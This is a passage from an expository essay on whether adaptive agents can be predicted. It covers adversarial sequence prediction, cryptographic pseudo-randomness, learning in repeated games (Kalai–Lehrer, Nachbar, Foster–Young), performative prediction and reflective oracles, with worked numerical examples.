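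Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, compares these numbers with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations. Since $2^{400}$ is larger than that, the short predictor can learn any sequence that our universe could produce. But nobody could run it, because one guess takes roughly $2^{2n+2}$ steps, which exceeds Lloyd's figure before the 200th symbol.

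### Simulating every opponent

Hibbard treats prediction as a contest of computing power in which an evader and a predictor play repeated matching pennies, each knowing the other's earlier choices. For a fixed time limit $f(n)$ on choosing the $n$th symbol, Hibbard proves that some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader that keeps within the limit, and that some evader does the same against every predictor that keeps within it.

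The winning predictor works by simulation:

1. After $n$ rounds it lists all programs of up to $n$ bits.
2. It gives each program its own past guesses as input and runs it for up to $f(n+1)$ steps.
3. It keeps the programs whose outputs match everything that the evader has played.
4. It guesses the next symbol of the first surviving program in alphabetical order.

The evader's own program is added to the list after finitely many rounds and is never eliminated. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Once it is on the list, each of these can cause at most one more wrong guess, because a wrong guess eliminates the program that produced it. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many errors. This holds even though the evader reacts to the predictor's past moves, because every simulated program reacts to them too.

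With the roles reversed, an evader wins by simulating all predictors within the limit and outputting the opposite of the guess it expects. The two results don't conflict, because a player that simulates every opponent within the limit must itself exceed the limit. Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. A player with a large enough advantage to simulate every possible opponent always wins eventually.

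The proof requires an enormous advantage, so Hibbard also ran experiments with modest programs. Each player used a lookup table to learn its opponent's behaviour, and the size of the table represented the player's computing resources. The tables usually started at the same size, then grew or shrank as the players won or lost rounds. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them.

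The design partly explains this outcome, because winning a round made it easier to win the next. Still, the outcome shows that small early leads can grow into complete dominance, even among simple learners. Hibbard suggests that the same process affects financial markets, warfare and politics, but the experiments don't test this.

More frequent random choices stabilised the game, so neither side could keep all the resources. A player that tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever its opponent's resources. Hibbard's programs had to imitate coin tosses with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates irregular-looking symbols from a starting value. A lookup table can't detect the pattern in these symbols, but a player that simulates every program would.

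### Agents that only look random

An observer with ordinary computers may be unable to find such a pattern if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, because computers multiply quickly but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on ordinary hardware. Any one-way function can be used to build a generator that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of symbols that no efficient program can tell from fair coin tosses. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

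Suppose an agent playing matching pennies uses a generator with a 2,000-bit program and a 128-bit key, and plays a million rounds. The program and key together describe the whole record in about 2,128 bits, so the universal mixture would lose roughly that many bits and then predict nearly every move. An efficient predictor would lose about a million bits, as many as if it had forecast every move as a fair coin flip. Trying all $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ or so possible keys would take about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion keys per second.

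The agent does very little computation. Its moves have a short description, so a preference for simplicity would lead to the right forecast, but the observer can't find the description in time. This weakens the case for treating an agent as just another computable source, because Solomonoff's bounds limit a predictor's errors but not the time it spends on each forecast.

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin linked prediction to cryptography in 1990. They suggested that efficient universal prediction is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist, but gave no proof, according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025). Hirahara and Nanashima proved a version of this in 2023, for prediction that succeeds on average over the sources that an efficient program might generate. Their predictor uses universal extrapolation, which draws the next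 symbol at random with the probabilities that a universal mixture gives it, given the record so far. Every program in the mixture must finish within a time limit.

Liu and Pass added a third equivalent condition in 2020. One-way functions fail to exist exactly when an efficient program can calculate the time-bounded complexity of typical random strings. A string's time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time. An observer who could measure simplicity efficiently could therefore also predict efficiently and break codes.

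### If time-bounded complexity were easy to compute

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) remove the restriction to prediction on average. They assume that an efficient program can approximate the time-bounded complexity of every string, not just typical ones. Under this assumption, they construct an algorithm that learns to predict any source that a short, fast program can generate, including sources that make random choices.

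In one version, the number of rounds the algorithm needs is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{\epsilon^2\,\delta},$$

where $s$ is the length of the source's program in bits, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the probabilities, and $\delta$ is the fraction of rounds in which the error may be larger. For a 100-bit program with both tolerances set at 0.1, this is 100,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors. They also show that no algorithm, however slow, can need fewer than about $s/\epsilon^2 + s/\delta$ rounds, or 11,000 in this example, again without constants.

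This version requires the total number of rounds as an input, and its running time grows steeply as $\delta$ falls. A second version avoids both problems but needs about $10^{13}$ rounds for the same tolerances and one-bit symbols, even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The results are therefore more a proof that efficient learning is possible in principle than a practical way to predict an opponent.

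The assumption is also stronger than the absence of one-way functions. If secure cryptography is possible, the assumption is false and the agent with the 128-bit key remains unpredictable. The result does identify the obstacle precisely. If observers could approximate the length of short, fast descriptions, they could also use that ability to make forecasts in a reasonable time.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove another result that needs no unproven assumption. For a fixed standard of accuracy, a family of random sequences has an efficient predictor exactly when efficient programs can compress each block of a sequence, given the earlier blocks, to nearly the shortest average length possible. They also describe a series of algorithms. If any efficient algorithm can predict such a family, one in the series can too. Putnam's construction can still defeat any one algorithm in the series, but a slower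 one later in the series then learns the resulting sequence. The hidden constants probably make all of these algorithms too slow to use.

The sources in these theorems print their outputs without reading the predictions. An agent that ran the prediction algorithm to contradict its predictions would need more time than the algorithm allows for its sources, so the guarantee wouldn't cover that agent.

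### What an evader needs

The main reply to Putnam is that the existence of a bad sequence doesn't mean any real agent will produce it. To produce it deliberately, an agent must know the predictor's rule and be able to run it in every round. An agent that targets the wrong rule can do very badly. If it plays 1, 0, 1, 0, ... to defeat Laplace's rule, but the observer predicts by counting which symbol follows which, the observer is right in every round from the fourth onwards. The observer can also choose its predictions at random, so that the agent can't calculate them in advance.

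The computing power needed for evasion gives the observer less protection. As Legg points out, reversing one symbol takes little computation, so an evader needs hardly more computing power than the predictor it copies. The observer is protected only when the agent lacks the computing power to run the predictor. A person who plays from memory may be unable to simulate even a simple statistical program, while a trading firm may have faster computers than whoever is forecasting its trades.

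Publishing the forecasts removes both obstacles, because an evader can then contradict each number without knowing how the observer arrived at it.

Several predictors with different rules are harder to evade than one. If two of them always make opposite guesses, one or the other is right in each round whatever the agent does. An evader facing ten predictors could always contradict the one with the fewest errors so far, a method that Legg uses in one of his proofs. This guarantees that each predictor is wrong in at least about a tenth of the rounds, whereas the evader could make a single predictor wrong in every round.

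The agent with a secret key doesn't need to know the observer's rule or have a fast computer, so the main reply doesn't apply to it. But it also does the observer less harm. Over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, an evader that can calculate every guess wins 1,000 pennies, while an agent that only looks random breaks even on average. Looking random also gets in the way of any goal that requires regular behaviour. A shopkeeper who opened at unpredictable hours would be hard to predict but would lose customers.

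## The case that rational agents cannot always learn to predict each other

Putnam's program and the evader are both designed to make a forecast fail, but prediction can also fail when neither side wants to deceive the other. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each one forecasts the other's next move and then does whatever is best for itself given that forecast. Each player is trying to predict another predictor, and both are adaptive sources because their moves depend on what the other has done.

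### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which two players both learn to predict each other. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every past move and cares somewhat less about later rounds than earlier ones. Each starts with a belief, a set of weights on the policies the other might be using. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and follows a best reply, a policy with the highest expected payoff given its belief.

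A belief has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight, however small, to the policy that the other player actually uses. If both beliefs have a grain of truth, both players learn to predict each other. The argument has four steps:

1. A belief is a mixture, so a grain of truth puts a fixed limit on the player's regret relative to somebody who knew the other's policy.
2. By Bayesian consistency, the player's forecasts approach the true probabilities of the other's moves along the course that the game takes.
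3. A best reply to the starting belief is still a best reply to the updated belief after any history that the player thought possible. Late in the game, both players are therefore making best replies to forecasts that are almost right.
4. Two policies that are best replies to each other form an equilibrium, so play comes to resemble that of an equilibrium.

These forecasts, like those of the universal mixture, may be wrong about replies to moves that nobody makes. For the last step, Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct a second pair of policies that behave as the players expect in those situations. This pair forms an equilibrium and produces nearly the same play.

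The theorem doesn't explain how a player's belief comes to have a grain of truth. By the diagonal argument, the belief has to neglect some policies, so it has a grain of truth only if the other player's actual policy is not one of them. That policy is a best reply to the other player's own belief, so whether one player's belief has a grain of truth depends on what the other player believes.

### Two players who each expect a coin

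Nachbar objects in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that under many natural beliefs, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not use. In the clearest case, from the later paper *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), each player is certain that the other tosses the same biased coin in every round, and is unsure only of the bias.

Suppose Ann and Ben hold this belief and play matching pennies. Ann wins when the choices match and Ben wins when they differ. If both consider every bias equally likely at first, they forecast each other by Laplace's rule. Ann plays the symbol she thinks Ben is more likely to play, and Ben plays the symbol he thinks Ann is less likely to play. Unless a forecast is exactly one half, only one move is best, so neither ever needs to toss a coin. If both play 1 when their forecast is one half, the match begins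 like this.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The runs keep getting longer, and in the first 1,000 rounds each player changes symbol only 22 times. But each sees about as many 0s as 1s from the other, so by the end both forecasts are within 0.03 of one half. A bystander who expected Ben to repeat his last move would have been wrong 22 times, while Ann still thinks he is tossing a nearly fair coin. Game theorists call this way of playing fictitious play, which dates from a 1951 paper by Brown. Nachbar comments that each player seems certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

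A belief can fail in the same way even if it includes the equilibrium policy. In an example from Nachbar's 1996 draft of the first paper, each player considers three policies possible: always 0, always 1 and a fair coin. If each player used one of the three, both beliefs would have a grain of truth. But a best reply depends on the opponent's first move. If Ben opens with 1, Ann can rule out "always 0", so she plays 1 from then on. For the same reason, Ben plays the opposite of Ann's first move from then on.

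Suppose both open with 1. From round 2 onwards, Ann always plays 1 and Ben always plays 0. Ben's switch leaves the fair coin as the only policy that Ann still considers possible. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so she has no reason to stop playing 1. She loses every round from then on, and each time she forecasts a probability of one half for Ben's move. Whatever the opening moves, one of the two players ends up in this position. Tossing a fair coin is a best reply only for a player who gives the other two policies no weight, so for both players to toss fair coins, they would have to hold equilibrium beliefs before the first round.

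### Why the best reply falls outside the family

Nachbar's general theorem concerns the family of policies that each player considers possible. One would like these families to have the following properties:

- They are learnable: if both players use policies from the families, their forecasts become accurate in almost all rounds.
- They are consistent: each player has a best reply inside the family that the other player considers possible.
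- They are diverse: if a program is in one family, the same program with its outputs relabelled is in the other, and every policy that randomises has a deterministic version in its family.

In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, no pair of families has all of these properties, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, the same is true of every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant move, meaning one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The result does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma when players are impatient, because defecting is then best whatever a player believes about the opponent.

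In the proof, every deterministic policy has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". The twin of Ann's policy is a policy for Ben that works out Ann's next move from the record and plays the other symbol. It needs only Ann's program and an instruction to reverse the output, so a diverse family for Ben includes it. If the families are learnable and Ben used the twin, Ann would learn to predict it. She would then expect to lose a penny in every round, though she could break even on average by tossing a coin. Her policy is therefore not a best reply in a situation she considers possible.

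So no deterministic policy in Ann's family is a best reply. Randomising doesn't help, because a best reply can randomise only between equally good moves. If a randomising policy were a best reply, its deterministic version would be one too.

The twin reverses its opponent's output, as Putnam's program does, but this argument doesn't require anyone to play the twin. Ann's best reply falls outside the family simply because she could learn to predict the twin. The argument is harder to dismiss than Putnam's because it doesn't require an opponent who knows the predictor's rule.

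Families defined by simplicity are diverse in this sense, including the family of all policies that remember only the last few rounds and the family of all policies that a computer program can carry out. A player who expects a simple opponent therefore needs a more complicated policy to take advantage of that simplicity. Nachbar notes that Dawid made a similar point in 1985, that a Bayesian's forecasting rule is more complicated than any source the Bayesian considers possible.

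The result applies to universal mixtures. If Ann's belief gives weight to every computable deterministic policy, then in matching pennies no computable deterministic policy is a best reply to that belief, or even close to one. Ann could instead choose a narrower belief that a program can calculate, and a program could then find a nearly best reply. But her belief would leave out some computable policies, and if Ben also chose a narrower belief, either player's reply could be a policy that the other had left out.

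Nachbar's theorem shows that an open-minded belief isn't enough to guarantee successful prediction, and that the players' beliefs must already fit each other to some extent. Nachbar doesn't claim that prediction must fail, or even that it is likely to. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong. For play to converge to equilibrium, a player needs to be able to learn only the other's optimal play, not every policy in the family. Norman shows that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by predicting each other correctly.

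### Matching pennies for ice cream

Someone could also answer Nachbar by finding a clever belief that is not diverse. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, rule out this answer for one kind of game by allowing any beliefs. They assume instead that the players don't know each other's tastes.

In their example, the players of matching pennies meet once a day and play for treats.

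| | Ben plays 0 | Ben plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays 0 | Ben buys Ann a milk shake | Ann buys Ben a bag of chips |
| Ann plays 1 | Ann buys Ben a coke | Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone |

Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other values each treat or the money it costs. After ten days, the record is as follows.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
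| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Assume for now that both care only about the next day. Ben seems to be alternating, so Ann expects a 0 and plays 0. If Ben is good at predicting Ann, he expects her 0 and plays 1, so her forecast is wrong. The same happens with any other pair of definite moves, because one player would always do better by switching. For both forecasts to be good, at least one player must choose at random, and a strictly rational player does that only when the two moves are exactly equally good.

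Let $p$ be the probability that Ben gives to Ann playing 1, and let $u$ be the value he puts on each outcome. He is indifferent only if

$$p\,u(\text{buy cone}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{eat chips}) = p\,u(\text{drink coke}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

The left-hand side is his expected payoff from playing 1, and the right-hand side is his expected payoff from playing 0. Suppose his forecast is 0.52, buying either treat costs him 1 unit of value, and a coke is worth 1 unit to him. The two sides are then equal only if the chips are worth exactly 7/6. If they are worth 1.17, he strictly prefers 1 and plays it with certainty.

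If Ben's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting an exact value like this is zero. His forecast depends only on his starting beliefs and the record of play, so it can't be adjusted to make the equation true. Ten days of play allow only $4^{10}$, or about a million, different records, and each record gives one forecast and so one equation. The probability that any of these equations holds is still zero, and the same is true across all records of any finite length. Therefore, with probability one, at least one player makes a bad forecast every day.

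### Foster and Young's theorem

James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, who might settle into some predictable pattern of threats and rewards. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a finite zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of the game gives every move a positive probability.
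- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- Both players see all past moves, a condition called perfect monitoring.
- Both are strictly rational, so they always choose exactly what maximises their expected payoff. They may be patient or impatient, as long as they give later payoffs less weight.
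- They may have any starting beliefs and any learning rule that uses only the observed moves.

The test of prediction is the average squared error. Let $p_t$ be a player's forecast probabilities in round $t$, and let $q_t$ be the probabilities with which the opponent actually chooses. The player learns to predict if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|^2 \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

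This allows occasional bad forecasts, provided they become rare. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, with probability 1. Play doesn't come close to equilibrium either.

The proof for patient players starts by assuming that both players learn to predict each other. There must then be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecasts are almost right. Because the game is nearly zero-sum, neither player can expect to gain much over this stretch. So Ann cannot be almost certain to play 1 in any of these rounds, because Ben would foresee it and could expect to win nearly a penny. Both players must therefore randomise throughout the stretch. Each must then be indifferent between, for example, playing only 0s and playing only 1s for many rounds, and payoffs that make them exactly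 indifferent again have probability zero.

The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's. A grain of truth in each player's belief would guarantee good forecasts, so for almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player's belief must lack one.

Foster and Young also consider any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts. There is then a positive probability that some player fails to learn to predict the others, because the payoffs might happen to resemble those of matching pennies. That probability may be tiny, so we can infer little from this corollary about how common the problem is.

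The failure is also easy to overstate. The manuscript's abstract describes a serious error in almost every round. The published abstract has the weaker claim that large errors occur a positive fraction of the time, which is closer to what the theorem's test measures.

Foster and Young's test is demanding because it compares Ann's forecast with what the actual Ben intends, which depends on tastes she can't see. Suppose that half of all the people Ben might be, given the record, would play 1 today. A forecast of one half is then correct for that population, though the actual Ben has already settled on one move. Foster and Young point out that forecasts that average correctly over tastes approach equilibrium but are wrong about almost every individual opponent. Nachbar suggests that when tastes are private, a fairer test is whether a player learns how moves depend on tastes. But an observer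 who wants to predict the next output of one particular agent needs to pass Foster and Young's test.

An observer who isn't playing may have an easier task. Foster and Young stress that the players can't predict each other, though their average behaviour may look regular from outside. Under fictitious play in games like matching pennies, for example, the long-run frequency of each move approaches its equilibrium probability. An outside observer could forecast these frequencies well, and might do better still by noticing the long runs in play like Ann and Ben's. The observer keeps this advantage only as long as the players don't react to the forecasts.

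### Near-best replies and wider beliefs

The argument from indifference depends on strict rationality. In matching pennies, a player who forecasts a 1 with probability 0.52 gains only 0.04 of a penny on average by choosing the better move instead of tossing a coin. A player content to come within 0.05 of a penny of the best payoff could therefore toss the coin without being exactly indifferent.

Allowing near-best replies does not by itself solve the problem for a Bayesian player, because Nachbar's 2003 theorem covers those replies too. Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) also gives up Bayes' rule. Each player holds a hypothesis about the other's policy, makes near-best replies to it, often tests it against the other's recent moves, and adopts a new one if it fails. The starting belief matters less because a player can later adopt a hypothesis that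 initially had zero weight, which a Bayesian can never do. However, a test can also reject a correct hypothesis after an unlucky run of moves.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, keep Bayes' rule and best replies but construct a better family of policies, which contains every computable policy and also best replies to beliefs about the family itself. They build it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They give up the assumption that an ordinary program can carry out the players' policies exactly. As with the universal mixture, a program can only produce estimates that eventually settle on the right probabilities.

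Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this family converge to approximate equilibrium in a repeated game whose payoffs they know. They report that a 2016 conference version had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The convergence result doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose players are unsure of each other's payoffs. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use players that pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act as if it were true, so their actions are no longer exact best replies to their beliefs as a whole.

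## The case for making the forecast part of the model

Morgenstern thought that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself, because people react to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster who takes the reaction into account can still be right. On this view, the forecaster should treat the reaction as one more fact to learn about the source, then look for a self-consistent forecast.

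### Public forecasts that come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the 1954 argument in modern terms. A forecast can change the outcome only if it is public. Let $R(f)$ be the outcome when the published forecast is $f$, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A public forecast is self-consistent if $R(f) = f$.

Simon's proof that such a forecast exists can be shown in a drawing. $R$ is a curve across a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The outcome equals the forecast along the square's diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is less than 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is greater than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

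Suppose some voters stay at home when they expect long queues, so that turnout is $60 - 0.5f$ per cent when the published forecast is $f$ per cent. A forecast of 60 produces a turnout of 30. The forecast matches the turnout only when $f = 60 - 0.5f$, which gives $f = 40$.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula could publish each turnout as the forecast for the next election. Starting from 60, the forecasts are 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and so on. The distance from 40 halves each time, because each point added to the forecast takes half a point off the turnout. If turnout is $100 - 1.5f$, 40 is still self-consistent, but the forecasts move away from it. Starting from 44, they are 44, 34, 49, 26.5 and 60.25, and they eventually alternate between 0 and 100.

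Modelling the reaction avoids this problem. Turnouts of 30 and 45 after forecasts of 60 and 30 determine the straight line, so the third forecast can be exactly 40. The same calculation works for the steeper reaction. Real turnouts also vary for other reasons, so a forecaster would need data from more than two elections. But a straight line has a short description, so an observer who prefers short descriptions would try it early, provided the record includes the published forecasts as well as the turnouts.

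*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that correct public forecasts are possible. John Muth built on them in 1961 with the theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the economic model that describes them. Modigliani and Simon were critical of that theory. Some critics reject the assumption that reactions have no jumps, and conclude that the 1954 result rarely applies.

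This objection is weaker for polls than for single opponents, so the 1954 argument is better suited to polls. If each of 10,000 voters has a different threshold for staying at home, total turnout changes in tiny steps as the forecast changes, and the curve is almost smooth. A single opponent in matching pennies switches moves as soon as the forecast passes one half.

### Retraining on the data that a forecast produces

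Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the modern version of this field in 2020 with a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Their forecaster uses a predictive model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights in a bank's credit-scoring formula, instead of publishing a single number. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data once people have reacted to the model, and let $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ be the model's average loss on data from $D$.

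A model $\theta_S$ is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S)).$$

A model $\theta_O$ is optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

$$\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

A bank can look for a stable model by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting the model to the data that its last version produced. This generalises the method of publishing the last turnout. Whether it works depends on three numbers:

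- $\varepsilon$, the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit
- $\gamma$, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum
- $\beta$, an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the turnout forecasts, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the theorem gives the same halving as before. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast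 exists.

The theory covers some strategic agents, such as loan applicants who want a good credit score. Each applicant changes the details on the application as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. In a simulation based on real credit data, applicants can change the number of their credit lines but not their age. The benefit is proportional to the change and the cost grows with its square, so each applicant changes a detail in proportion to the weight the bank puts on it. The applicants' total reaction is smooth, and retraining converges if changes are costly enough.

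*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth reaction, whereas other approaches derive the reaction from what the agents want. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data each time. An opponent that stays predictable while the stakes are low and changes later violates this assumption, because its reaction depends on the history of the game as well as the current forecast.

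Later methods converge more often. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, fit each model to data from several earlier rounds. This reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and can do so faster than ordinary retraining can be guaranteed to. Older data can help with the steep turnout reaction, $100 - 1.5f$. If the forecaster publishes the average of the last two turnouts, the forecasts are 44, 34, 41.5, 43.4, 36.3 and 40.2, and gradually settle at 40. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists further variants, including one for a forecaster who is unsure of the data distribution and one that protects under-represented groups.

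### Correct forecasts that are poor ones

A self-consistent forecast isn't always the one with the lowest loss. Suppose a visitor to a video platform clicks on a video with probability $0.6 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the forecast probability of a click, because the platform displays likely choices more prominently. A forecast of 0.75 is self-consistent and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, since it leads to a click with probability 0.77, but its average squared error is only 0.183. The higher forecast does better because it makes the visitor easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

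When the reaction is weak, stable and optimal forecasts are close together. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

With a stronger reaction, the self-consistent forecast can be the worst one available. If the visitor clicks with probability $0.1 + 0.8f$, only a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, and its average squared error is 0.25. Every other forecast has a smaller error, and a forecast of 0 or 1 has an error of only 0.1. Retraining still leads to 0.5 from any starting point, because each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that methods for finding stable models can converge to the highest-loss model in this way. The title refers to the fact that a forecaster never finds a reason to doubt a stable model in the data it produces.

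Perdomo shows how to find valid forecasts even for reactions with jumps, but those forecasts may explain none of the variation in the outcomes. They may also pass some tests of validity and fail others. If officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one half, a forecaster who alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 will see many cases half the time, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo's method guarantees success only on tests that change gradually with the forecast, and those hardly distinguish 0.499 from 0.501. A test that separated the two would show that cases were always high after a forecast of 0.499 and always low after 0.501.

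A source can also have several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose that when a forecaster predicts that a share $f$ of workers will join a strike, the share that joins is $3f^2 - 2f^3$. Forecasts of 0, one half and 1 would all come true. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 and keeps publishing the last result will move toward 0, and one who starts at 0.6 will move toward 1. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to publish, and the forecaster who chooses one also decides whether the strike happens. Economists studied similar cases in the 1980s as "sunspot" equilibria, in which an event with no economic importance can determine which self-fulfilling outcome occurs.

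### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Two players who reason about each other face a harder version of the same problem. If Ann's program runs Ben's to predict his move, and Ben's runs Ann's, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces simulation with the reflective oracle that Wyeth and colleagues later used. Each query to the oracle is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given $p$. That program may itself query the oracle, even about its own output.

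A reflective oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. This last rule makes a consistent set of answers possible.

Consider an evader that asks an oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it, so the oracle must randomize. If it says yes with probability $a$, the evader outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $1-a$ were above one half, the oracle would have to say yes every time, which would make $1-a$ equal to 0. If $1-a$ were below one half, the oracle would have to say no every time, which would make it equal to 1. The only consistent value is $a = 1/2$, so the evader outputs each symbol half the time.

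This solution resembles Simon's. The evader's reaction jumps when the answer changes from no to yes, but it varies linearly with the probability of a yes, so a self-consistent probability exists. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer consistently about all programs at once, so an evader can't escape by asking the same question many times to detect the coin tosses.

The officials who react to a published Covid forecast are still a problem, because they see an exact number. The oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, and no finite number of them reveals the exact probability.

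An agent can use the oracle to choose its best move. Suppose a win in matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss 0, and Ben plays 1 with probability $q$. Ann wins by matching, so playing 1 is worth $q$ to her and playing 0 is worth $1-q$. She asks the oracle whether $q > 1/2$ and plays 1 if the answer is yes. Ben asks the same question about Ann and plays 0 if the answer is yes. The only consistent answers make both players choose each symbol half the time, which is the equilibrium of the game. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers rather than from a decision by either player. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their moves this way play an equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and moves.

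### A class that contains its own best replies

These agents have access to each other's programs, at least through the oracle. The players that Wyeth and colleagues study have to learn each other's policies from the record. The class of possible policies consists of everything that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Wyeth and colleagues show in four steps that it contains its own best replies:

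1. Some programs run for ever without choosing a move, so the probabilities of their moves add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible moves, which turns every program into a proper policy.
2. All the policies can now go in a single list, so a program with the oracle can carry out a mixture of them. The mixture therefore belongs to the class.
3. A player who forecasts the opponent with this mixture can ask the oracle which of two moves has the higher expected payoff. The best reply therefore also belongs to the class.
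4. Each player's mixture gives positive weight to every policy in the class, so it gives positive weight to the other player's best reply.

The players' beliefs thus have a grain of truth, so by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play in a repeated game with known payoffs converges to approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing each symbol about half the time.

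In unknown games, each player draws a hypothesis at random, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. If the game is computable, the probability that a player is within any given tolerance of its best reply approaches 1. The players needn't know at the start that they have opponents. Like the universal mixture's forecasts, these policies are limit-computable, which means a program's estimates of them eventually settle on the right values.

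Wyeth and colleagues explain why earlier impossibility theorems don't rule this out. Nachbar's theorem applies only if every randomising policy in a family has a deterministic version in the same family, and this class contains a randomising policy without one. In round $t$, that policy queries the oracle about the move of the $t$-th program on the list and plays the opposite move. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each makes at least one move that the randomising policy would never make.

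Foster and Young's argument depends on drawing payoffs from a continuous range, so that exact indifference has probability zero. Here the payoffs must be computable, and a number drawn from a continuous range almost never is. For computable payoffs, the oracle can make a player exactly indifferent. When Ann and Ben played for treats and the chips were worth 1.17, Ben's forecast of 0.52 made him prefer to play 1, but a forecast of about 0.5204 would have left him indifferent. The oracle can adjust his forecast by that much through the missing probability it assigns to programs that never choose a move.

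This answers Kalai and Lehrer's question of whether a wide class with a grain of truth exists. It is less convincing as an account of how real players learn, because the players' beliefs are consistent with each other only because a device accounts for every player's reasoning in advance.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

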